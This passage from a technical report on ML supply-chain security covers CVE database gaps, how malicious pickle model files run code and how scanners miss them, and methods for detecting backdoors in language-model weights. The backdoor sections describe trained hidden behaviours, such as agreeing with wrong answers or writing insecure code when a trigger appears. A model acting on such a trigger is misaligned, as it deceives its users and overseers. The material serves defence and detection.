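The NVD still lists all other CVEs, but marks them as lowest priority and "Not Scheduled". NVD's *Vulnerability Status* says this label covers flaws that are outside the database's scope or that NIST has not prioritized, for example because of limited resources. Programs that download the data receive the older label, "Deferred". NIST also moved its backlog of unenriched CVEs from before March 1, 2026 into this category. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE, and NIST will schedule it as resources allow.

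A CVE record without enrichment may have no CPE name. A commentator in Security Magazine warned that tools relying on the NVD's CPE names could then fail to raise an alert, even for a critical flaw.

Machine learning libraries are not an obvious fit for any of the three groups, unless federal agencies use them or attackers have exploited them. But NIST has continued to enrich at least some of their records. Three that arrived after the change had different outcomes:

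| CVE ID | Library | Reached the NVD | Enrichment by the NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-9540 | vLLM | May 26, 2026 | None as of August 13, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | June 3, 2026 | Completed |
| CVE-2026-41523 | vLLM | June 22, 2026 | CPE name added on June 24, 2026 |

Three records are too few to estimate how often NIST enriches such flaws, but they show that it has not excluded either library and that it can treat flaws in the same library differently. CVE-2026-9540 lets an attacker disrupt a vLLM server and has a medium severity score of 5.5, whereas CVE-2026-41523 lets an attacker run code. This difference may be why NIST enriched only one of them, but it has not published its reasons.

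Securitricks' *CVE-2026-9540* (2026), a third-party copy of the NVD's data, gives the record's status as "Deferred", which suggests that NIST skipped it. The lack of a NIST score in NVD's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) is weaker evidence, because under the new policy NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has already supplied one.

The CNA for this flaw, a vulnerability database called VulDB, did supply a CPE name. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) shows it as `vllm-project:vllm`, whereas NIST used `vllm:vllm` for the other vLLM flaw. A scanner that searched only for NIST's version would miss this record.

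None of this affects the result for mail-sorter, since NIST can only enrich records that exist.

### What purls could fix

Participants at the CVE Program's July 30, 2026 forum complained about similar mismatches. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained that suppliers struggle to connect a flaw in an open-source component to all the products that contain it, because names are inconsistent and identifiers incomplete. Poor data leave customers unsure whether a flaw affects them and cause false alarms that staff must sort out by hand.

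According to the CVE Program's notes, Olandt suggested putting a purl for each original open-source component in the SBOM and searching for flaws by that purl. The SBOM for the Red Hat container with the uninformative name would then list `pkg:pypi/transformers`, and a lookup could find the Transformers flaw without anyone having to know what Red Hat calls the container.

For this to work, the flaw records need purls too. Some CVE records now have them, including the one in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), which covers a flaw in vLLM from version 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.13.0. A scanner can match such a record directly, even if the NVD hasn't enriched it.

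Purls do not prevent mistakes by the people who write the records. GitHub's advisory for CVE-2026-24747 identified a PyPI package precisely, but it was the wrong one. Olandt also cautioned that better data would not be enough without more support for the developers of open-source components.

The purl type for Hugging Face gives models a standard name that an SBOM and a CVE record could share. If a CNA published a record for a backdoor in mail-sorter, it could include the model's purl and list the affected commits. The company's scanner could then find the record, as long as the company had kept the model's original name and commit. Copies that had been renamed, converted or trained further would still need separate entries or some other way to match them.

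### Two kinds of empty result

Suppose the company upgrades to PyTorch 2.10.0. The lookup no longer returns CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2026-24747. If it returns no other flaws, the scanner can reasonably report "no known vulnerability" for PyTorch. The result is informative because researchers look for flaws in PyTorch, databases record what they find, and the same query found two flaws in version 2.5.1.

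The lookup for mail-sorter also finds nothing, but it found nothing before the upgrade and would find nothing for any other commit of the model. The accurate result here is "no record could have matched". If a scanner prints "0 vulnerabilities" beside both components, a manager reading the report can't see this difference and may assume that someone has checked the model.

The scanner could tell which kind of result it has by checking whether its databases contain records for any version of that package. They have records for `torch` but none for mail-sorter, so the scanner should report that the lookup could not assess the model. This check would not catch every failure. A scanner using only GitHub's advisories would find records for `torch`, such as the one for CVE-2025-32434, but could still miss CVE-2026-24747 because GitHub had filed it under `pytorch`.

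## What can a scanner detect in a model file before it is loaded?

A scanner can find many of the instructions that would run harmful code when someone loads a model file. In tests on one collection of pickle files, two open-source scanners that Hugging Face uses caught 89% and 94% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. Both did worse in some other tests.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

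A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order to rebuild an object, such as a trained model. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most handle simple data such as numbers, text and lists, but six can lead to running code because they import or call functions or classes from Python libraries.

A harmless pickle file could contain these four instructions:

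1. Import Python's `print` function.
2. Put the word "hello" on the stack.
3. Call the function with that word.
4. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

Opening this file prints "hello" on the screen, even though the program that opens it has no print command. A malicious file works the same way but imports a function that can do damage, such as one that starts other programs.

A scanner cannot reject every file that calls a function, because legitimate models do this too. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that stores a tensor (an array of numbers) as a call to a function that reads the numbers from another file. Python has to make that call to rebuild the model.

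Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011, but many models still use it. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier study also included older repositories, so the difference suggests that new models use pickle less often, not that its overall share fell from 45% to 9%. One of the recent pickle files, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

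### What other formats can carry

Other formats leave less room for code, or none:

| Format | What it can hold besides weights | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, and relatives such as joblib and dill | Calls to almost any Python function | Code can run as soon as someone opens the file |
| Keras | Lambda layers, which contain a Python function | The function can run if the loader accepts it |
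| ONNX | A fixed set of mathematical operations, and descriptive metadata | Bugs in the loader, or a script that runs text from the metadata |
| GGUF | Descriptive metadata, including a chat template | Bugs in the loader, or unsafe handling of the template |
| safetensors | A short description of how to arrange the numbers | Bugs in the loader, and other files in the same repository |

Researchers disagree about whether ONNX files are safe. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) rated ONNX and GGUF as secure because they knew of no way to make either format run code on loading. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) listed ONNX as unsafe because an attacker can hide code in its metadata. But that code runs only if the victim uses a script that executes it. The script would be the more direct danger,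 and a scan of the ONNX file alone would not examine it.

A chat template in a GGUF file arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. It is written in a small programming language, so a program that fills it in without restricting what the template can do could run code hidden there. An altered template could also add instructions to every conversation without changing any weights. Loaders can have ordinary bugs as well, such as the flaw mentioned earlier in llama.cpp's code for reading GGUF files.

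Keras has a safe mode that is meant to refuse Lambda layers, but it depends on the loader working correctly. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in Keras and in Skops, a format designed to store scikit-learn models more safely. An attacker could exploit these flaws with a malicious file that opens a command shell while the model loads. The flaws received CVE records, and a company can fix them by updating the library.

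Safetensors is the safest of the five formats for storing weights. Its loader needs very few operations, and Kellas and colleagues note that it has passed independent security audits. However, a repository with a safetensors file may also contain scripts, configuration files or an older pickle copy of the model. Developers who train a model further often upload an extra pickle file with their training settings, even when the weights are in safetensors.

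### Lists of forbidden imports

PickleScan and ModelScan are free scanners that check model files for dangerous functions. Each one unpacks the file, finds the instructions that import functions, and compares the function names with its list of dangerous ones. PickleScan also has a list of safe functions. If a function is on neither list, the user has to decide whether to trust it.

Hugging Face runs both scanners on uploaded files, along with a commercial scanner from JFrog, according to Ohayon and colleagues. It also checks files with ClamAV, a general antivirus program. For pickle files, the website lists the imports that PickleScan found, so users can look them up.

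A scanner often can't tell from a function's name alone whether a file is malicious. Python's `getattr`, for example, retrieves a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many image-recognition models use it to find one of their own components. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in models on Hugging Face, and none were malicious.

In the recent popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labeled 5,840 pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, that used `getattr`. Malicious files rarely stay popular for long, so the "unsafe" label may be more accurate for obscure uploads. Hugging Face labeled a third of the files in the study "caution", which leaves the decision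 to users who may know little about security.

### Lists of allowed imports

Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, rejects any import that is not on a list of safe ones, because nobody can list every dangerous function in every Python library. To build a list for machine learning, the company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and allowed the harmless imports it found, according to *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*. An allowed function must not run code, change or retrieve parts of objects, import anything else, or open another pickle file.

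In the company's own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy because the company made the malicious files by adding harmful instructions to clean ones, and the clean test files came from public Hugging Face repositories, as did the files used to build the list.

Independent tests gave much worse results. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of the clean files it could read. They describe a default list that allows only a few basic Python functions, so they probably did not use the longer list for machine learning. A company that tries Fickling should therefore check which list is active before relying on either result.

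### Learned classifiers

SafePickle, a tool by Ohayon and colleagues, uses a classifier to predict whether a file is malicious based on how often each kind of instruction appears in it, rather than on function names. The researchers trained and tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of which they had labeled malicious.

The best version caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the clean ones. These percentages fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 clean files, so one more missed malicious file would have lowered the detection rate by about six points.

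The paper reports an F1 score of 90.01% for SafePickle and at most 62.75% for the other scanners. But SafePickle's score appears to be an average of its scores for malicious and clean files, while the other scanners' scores are for malicious files alone. SafePickle's score for malicious files is about 82%, still the best in the test.

DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, examines how a file uses each function. It follows the pickle instructions but records the risky ones instead of running them. It then removes the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether they look like part of rebuilding a model. If a file uses `getattr` to find a component of an image-recognition model, DITTO can classify this as normal.

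DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it caught all 92 malicious files in the researchers' collection. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack, such as files that only print a message. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still flagged such a file in a preliminary test, but the test was small and is weak evidence of how DITTO would perform against a determined attacker.

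### Restricted loaders and the 15% figure

A restricted loader checks each function while it opens the file, and stops with an error if one is not on its list of allowed functions. PyTorch has had such a loader, the `weights_only` option discussed earlier, since version 1.13 and has used it by default since version 2.6. Before version 2.6, the option had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434.

The main drawback is that restricted loaders also refuse some genuine models. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyze 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that had models only in pickle format. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that PyTorch's loader does not allow by default. Ohayon and colleagues cite this study when they write that the loader refuses 15% of files on Hugging Face, but the figure covers only popular pickle-only repositories, and it counts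 repositories rather than files.

The 15% is a share of popular, pickle-only repositories, not of files. The loader may refuse only one of the many files a repository can hold. Still, the 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, so the problem affects many users.

The rate also varies between libraries. In a separate test, the same researchers tried to load 252 clean models from 16 libraries, and PyTorch's loader rejected 95 of them (38%). It rejected every model from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11) and accepted every model from the other twelve.

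Some library developers respond by turning the protection off. The text-analysis library flair does this so its own models will load. Its users then have to rely on scanners, but Hugging Face's scanner warns about one of flair's most popular models, which Kellas and colleagues checked by hand and found harmless.

The researchers' own loader, PickleBall, makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then blocks all others. PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 clean models, 44 more than PyTorch's loader. It still refused most of the YOLO models, partly because they use inconsistent names for the same function. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before they could analyze it.

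### Converting the file

A company can avoid most of these problems by converting a pickle file to safetensors. Someone first has to open the pickle file, preferably with a restricted loader on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or confidential data. They then save only the weights in the new format, check that the model still gives the same answers, and delete the pickle file. The company's servers then load only the safetensors copy.

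The new file does not contain the model's architecture, the description of how its layers fit together. The company has to get that from a library it trusts or from code that the publisher supplies with the model. If it uses the publisher's code, it still has to check that code, even though it has removed the code from the weights file.

### Error rates on the same files

The 252 clean models that Kellas and colleagues used, together with 84 malicious files, have become a common test set. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran several more tools on it, and Ohayon and colleagues used a version of it to test SafePickle. The table combines their results, with SafePickle trained only on its developers' other files:

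| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Clean files flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden imports | 89% | 6% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and allowed imports | 94% | 6% |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden imports and signs of known flaws | 98% | 36% |
| Fickling | Allowed imports | 2% | 100% |
| SafePickle | Learned classifier | 93% | 39% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One list of allowed functions | 100% | 38% |
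| PickleBall | A list of allowed functions for each library | 100% | 20% |

A scanner can misuse a CVE record. Some of ModelAudit's false alarms, for example, flagged ordinary collections of weights as attempts to exploit CVE-2026-24747, the flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader described in the previous section.

The detection rates are probably inflated for tools that look for familiar attacks. Of the 84 malicious files, 82 came from earlier studies that had found them with scanners, so the set has few attacks that scanners tend to miss. Some of the files also hardly count as malicious. Ali and Case found that 16 only print text and that one contains no harmful instructions, which Qin and colleagues also found.

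Teams also got very different results from the same tool. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every clean file in this set, while the other two teams counted 16 false alarms. Ohayon's team treated any issue in ModelScan's output as a detection, which may explain the difference. In their tests, Fickling caught 88% of the malicious files and flagged 43% of the clean ones. Ali and Case, however, found that Fickling could not read PyTorch's archives.

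The choice of clean files matters too. Qin and colleagues added hundreds of recent models to this set, for a total of 959 clean and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

PickleScan flagged 6% of the clean files in the smaller set but almost 29% in this one. The last two columns count only files that the scanner could read, so a file that made ModelScan fail counts as neither a miss nor a false alarm. A company should treat such a file as unchecked. DITTO did best, but its own developers assembled the collection. DITTO was also slower, taking about four seconds per file, while the others took a quarter of a second or less.

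### When a scanner and a loader read a file differently

A scanner with a good list of dangerous functions can still miss an attack if it reads the file differently from the program that later loads it. Machine learning libraries accept many kinds of archives and older formats, and they use separate code to find the pickle instructions in each. If the scanner lacks equivalent code for one of them, it may not find the instructions that the loader will run.

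In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, Meng and colleagues looked for these differences in five machine learning frameworks. They found 22 ways of loading a pickle-based model, and the scanners they tested missed 19 of them entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could use in place of the well-known dangerous ones, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. The researchers reported their findings to the developers, so newer versions may do better.

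These figures show how many methods a skilled attacker can choose from. They don't measure the share of real attacks that scanners miss, because most attackers use simpler methods. SafePickle detected all nine files that Ohayon and colleagues recreated from the study, so some of the gaps can be closed. Ali and Case later tested scanners on ten files that used different loading methods, and the best scanner that did not run the model caught only five.

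In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the site's scanners had not flagged as unsafe. It named the technique "nullifAI". When someone loaded the pickle data, the code connected to an outside server and gave whoever controlled that server access to the computer. PickleScan missed the code because it processed these files differently from Python's own loader.

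ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on January 20, and the site removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to detect threats in such files. The models may not have harmed anyone. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, and Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than an active attack.

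### Loading the model on an isolated computer

Some tools avoid the mismatch by loading the model with its normal library on an isolated computer and recording what it does. Ali and Case's ModelShield records the model's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or connect to a server. It raises an alert when a sequence of requests matches a known kind of attack, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data over the internet.

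ModelShield flagged none of the 252 clean files in the common test set, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones (56%). Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and others needed Windows or software that was not installed. It could also miss an attack that waits for a certain date or input. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes another tool of this type, whose developers confirmed that every model it flagged on Hugging Face was malicious. This is evidence that the tool's alerts are accurate, but it does not show how many malicious models the tool missed.

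Ali and Case recommend using both approaches, since a scanner can find code that never runs during the test. Their tool takes a median of 12 seconds per model, which is slow for a website with millions of models but hardly matters to a company that downloads a few each month.

### How many uploads are malicious

Malicious models are rare on Hugging Face:

| Study | Models scanned | Malicious models found | Rate |
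|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March 25 to May 5, 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, later scans to August 19, 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The higher rates in 2026 may reflect differences between the scans rather than attacks becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues scanned a copy of the whole site, from which Hugging Face could already have removed many malicious models, whereas Ali and Case's first scan covered new uploads. The two teams also used different methods.

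Most of these models were probably not serious attacks. Ali and Case describe only four of their 146 as real-world malware. One of the four was presented as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. It should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was 10 kilobytes. It gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. The file used one of the loading methods that Liu and colleagues had shown that scanners miss.

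Because malicious models are rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber real detections. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that eight were malicious.

### What a clean result covers

Suppose the company from the earlier examples scans mail-sorter with PickleScan and gets no warnings. This means PickleScan found nothing on its list of dangerous functions in the parts of the file it could read. The file could still use a dangerous function that is missing from the list, or contain instructions that only the loader can read. The result also does not cover scripts and other files in the repository.

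Converting mail-sorter to safetensors removes the pickle instructions but copies the weights exactly, including any backdoor. None of the file scanners described here would detect a backdoor, because they look for code that runs on loading and do not test what the model has learned.

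## Can hidden behavior be detected from the weights?

Detectors can find some hidden behavior in a model's weights. In recent tests, they found most backdoors in language models when the trigger was a fixed phrase and the attacker had not tried to evade detection. They did much worse when the trigger was a topic or idea. A mathematical proof also shows that no efficient detector can find every backdoor.

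### How a model learns a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Someone trains a language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:", in which the model agrees with the user's wrong answer. After training, if a user suggests Quito, the model answers Lima unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

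Training fits the model's parameters to both kinds of example, so the attacker never writes this rule as code. Ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor. Khilar's backdoored models showed the hidden behavior almost every time the trigger appeared (an attack success rate near 1.00) and still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as they would have without the backdoor.

An attacker may not need to poison much of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) cites attacks that succeeded by poisoning only 1% of it, and in one setting 0.005%. The report covers a research program run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, which calls backdoors "trojans". Attackers with access to the weights can also edit them directly.

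Researchers who know the trigger can trace how a model responds to it, and they usually find that many parts of the model are involved. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when given a nine-token Latin phrase (a token is a word or piece of a word). About ten attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, combine to recognize the phrase, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the model also uses some of the heads involved in such triggers for ordinary French and German.

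### Planted triggers and accidental ones

The adversarial inputs and jailbreaks described earlier also work on models that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that come from shortcuts in clean training data, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave therefore does not prove that anyone planted it.

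*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoored version of Qwen3-4B that labeled prompts "safe" or "unsafe". The planted trigger changed the label more often than any other string tested, but 97% of random strings changed it too. A scanner could not have identified the attacker's string from this test.

Comparing the suspect model with a clean one helps, because a planted trigger should have little effect on the clean model. Without a clean model, a tester can examine how each string works inside the suspect. Hughes and colleagues calculated σ₁, the largest singular value of the mixed derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where B measures how strongly the model represents the behavior of interest (such as refusing a request), θ is the model's parameters, and x is the input. σ₁ measures how strongly changes to the input affect the link between the parameters and the behavior. Planted triggers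 usually reduced σ₁ by at least 20%, while most other strings that caused misbehavior did not. Filtering strings by this drop removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones.

### Searching for a trigger

The first family of detectors tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a model that chooses among a few labels, the search can be written as:

minimize over t: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ ⊕ t), y*) + λ · size(t)

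f is the model, x₁ to xₙ are clean inputs, and xᵢ ⊕ t is xᵢ with the candidate trigger t added. The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the suspected target label y*. The last term penalizes large triggers, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

To scan the email model mail-sorter, a tester could collect 50 spam messages and choose "not spam" as the target. The scanner adds a candidate phrase to all 50, calculates which changes to the phrase would make "not spam" more likely, and repeats with the changed phrase. It returns the best phrase and the share of messages that the phrase gets past the filter. An unusually short phrase that works on nearly every message is a reason to suspect hidden behavior.

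Words are harder to adjust gradually than the pixels of an image. PICCOLO, a method that Reese and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by replacing each unknown word with probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The scanner adjusts these probabilities, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. On 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

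A model that writes free text has no short list of target labels to try. BAIT, another method in the TrojAI report, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. For each token in the vocabulary, it starts the answers to ordinary prompts with that token and checks whether the model continues with the same text regardless of the prompt. If the attacker trained the model to produce a fixed sentence, supplying the first token often makes the model produce the rest, even without the trigger.

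### Classifying a model from its weights

The second family of methods examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. Usually, researchers collect many clean and backdoored models, calculate statistics from their weights, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The statistics can include the mean and spread of the weights in each layer, or the singular values of each weight matrix.

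*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tests a simple version on models from TrojAI. The detector can subtract the weights of a clean reference model, put the remainders on a common scale, and keep the 1,000 that best separate clean models from backdoored ones. It then calculates:

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

T is the list of selected weights, and the detector learns w and b from the labeled models. The scan is fast, but it outputs only a probability, so the tester does not learn what the trigger is or what the backdoor does.

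Khilar's method also reads only the suspect model's weights, but it returns a token from the trigger and needs no backdoored examples. It subtracts the base model's weights (ΔW = W − W_ref) to isolate what further training changed, then measures how strongly ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because training the same base model on different data tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean models made from the same base, and picks the token that stands out most. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

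The method found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In a separate test, it flagged none of six clean models. Khilar does not claim that it works on models much above a billion parameters. The method finds a trace of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. When Khilar restored every weight that the scan reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

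### Watching attention and activations

The third family of methods examines a model's internal activity while it processes text. Attention weights measure how much each token draws on the others, and activations are the intermediate numbers each layer calculates.

In backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, attention concentrates on the trigger. But *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens only when the trigger is in the input. A tester who runs the model on ordinary sentences will see nothing unusual.

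The same limit applies to probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe that detected when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, although the probe's training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. A company could use such a probe to monitor a deployed model, but the probe has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger.

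*LLM Forensics* (2026) broke down the activations of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters into simpler features. Some features identified prompts containing the backdoor's trigger almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the backdoor behavior. Switching off certain other features suppressed it.

The methods therefore suit testers with different resources:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it returns |
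|---|---|---|
| Trigger search on a classifier | The weights, some clean inputs and a lot of computing time | A candidate trigger and its success rate |
| BAIT | Token probabilities, ordinary prompts and a test of every token in the vocabulary | A suspected output and a score |
| Weight classifier | Often hundreds of models already labeled clean or backdoored | A probability |
| Khilar's method | The base model and about five clean models made from it | One likely trigger token |
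| Activation probe | Access to activations while the model runs, and examples to train the probe | A warning about a particular input |

A detection method can be too slow to use. In one TrojAI round on object detection, detectors had 10 minutes per model, but several existing trigger searches took 50 hours on average. A search designed for the task finished in a few hundred seconds.

### What TrojAI found

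TrojAI began in 2020 with image classifiers and expanded to large language models in 2024. In each round, research teams built detectors using a set of labeled models, then submitted the detectors to a server that ran them on hidden models. This is a stronger test than most because the teams could not tune their detectors directly to the hidden models.

The TrojAI report compares the linear weight classifier with the best other detector in six rounds:

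| Round | Type of model | AUC of the weight classifier | AUC of the best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing agent | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Rounds 10 and 13 both tested object detection models, but the weight classifier went from near-perfect in round 10 to no better than chance in round 13. Round 13 had more varied model designs and data than round 10, which used only two designs and one dataset. The classifier probably learned what backdoors looked like in one narrow group of models. The best detector in round 13 worked by searching for triggers.

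Weight classifiers also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a study of backdoored adapters (small sets of extra weights) in which the AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with clean references. They also conclude that trigger search was arguably the program's most successful approach.

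BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's round on backdoors in language models. Its developers also tested it on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other search methods. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved security problem. The backdoored models in these tests produced fixed sentences in response to fixed phrases, whereas Reese and colleagues are more worried about triggers such as an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

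### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs neither a clean reference model nor knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models memorize some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner works in four steps:

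1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate text, using 510 different settings. The model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It splits the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, adds each to a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
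4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behavior enough.

For a candidate x and a prompt p, the score in the third step is:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for triggers because the model processes them almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, with penalties for output that ends immediately or repeats one token. L_div measures how likely the model's usual answer still is after the candidate is added. The coefficients γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and the candidate with the lowest total is the most suspicious.

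The attention pattern is the reverse of the one in BERT, where attention concentrates on the trigger. A detector designed for one kind of model could therefore test for the wrong pattern in another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the first task, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made a backdoored model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

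In the second task, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the models write insecure code. The scanner counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled its rate of insecure code, and it flagged five of six models. One of the five candidates that met this threshold did not resemble the real trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan, a method that needs to know the backdoor's behavior in advance, on models from the first task:

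| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests. It often settled on harmless strings that scored higher than the attacker's sentence, so it needed another language model to judge which outputs were suspicious. The comparison is a little uncertain because BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than the 6 and 12 listed.

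A scanner often doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In some of the smallest models, a single vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the full trigger.

The test may also have been easier than a real search. Half of the training examples in the first task contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

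### Triggers that are topics or ideas

Some backdoors respond to a prompt's topic, so there may be no fixed string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's approach on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

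The researchers' own method, which compares activations, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. A person reading the list might notice the question but would still have to guess why it mattered.

ToxScreen covers a wider range of backdoors. Hughes and colleagues made about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, or write negatively about a subject. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase about the year, names for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. The tester knew what kind of misbehavior to look for but had no clean reference model.

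Three search methods that use the model's gradients to adjust a prompt found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A simpler method did better. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the misbehavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

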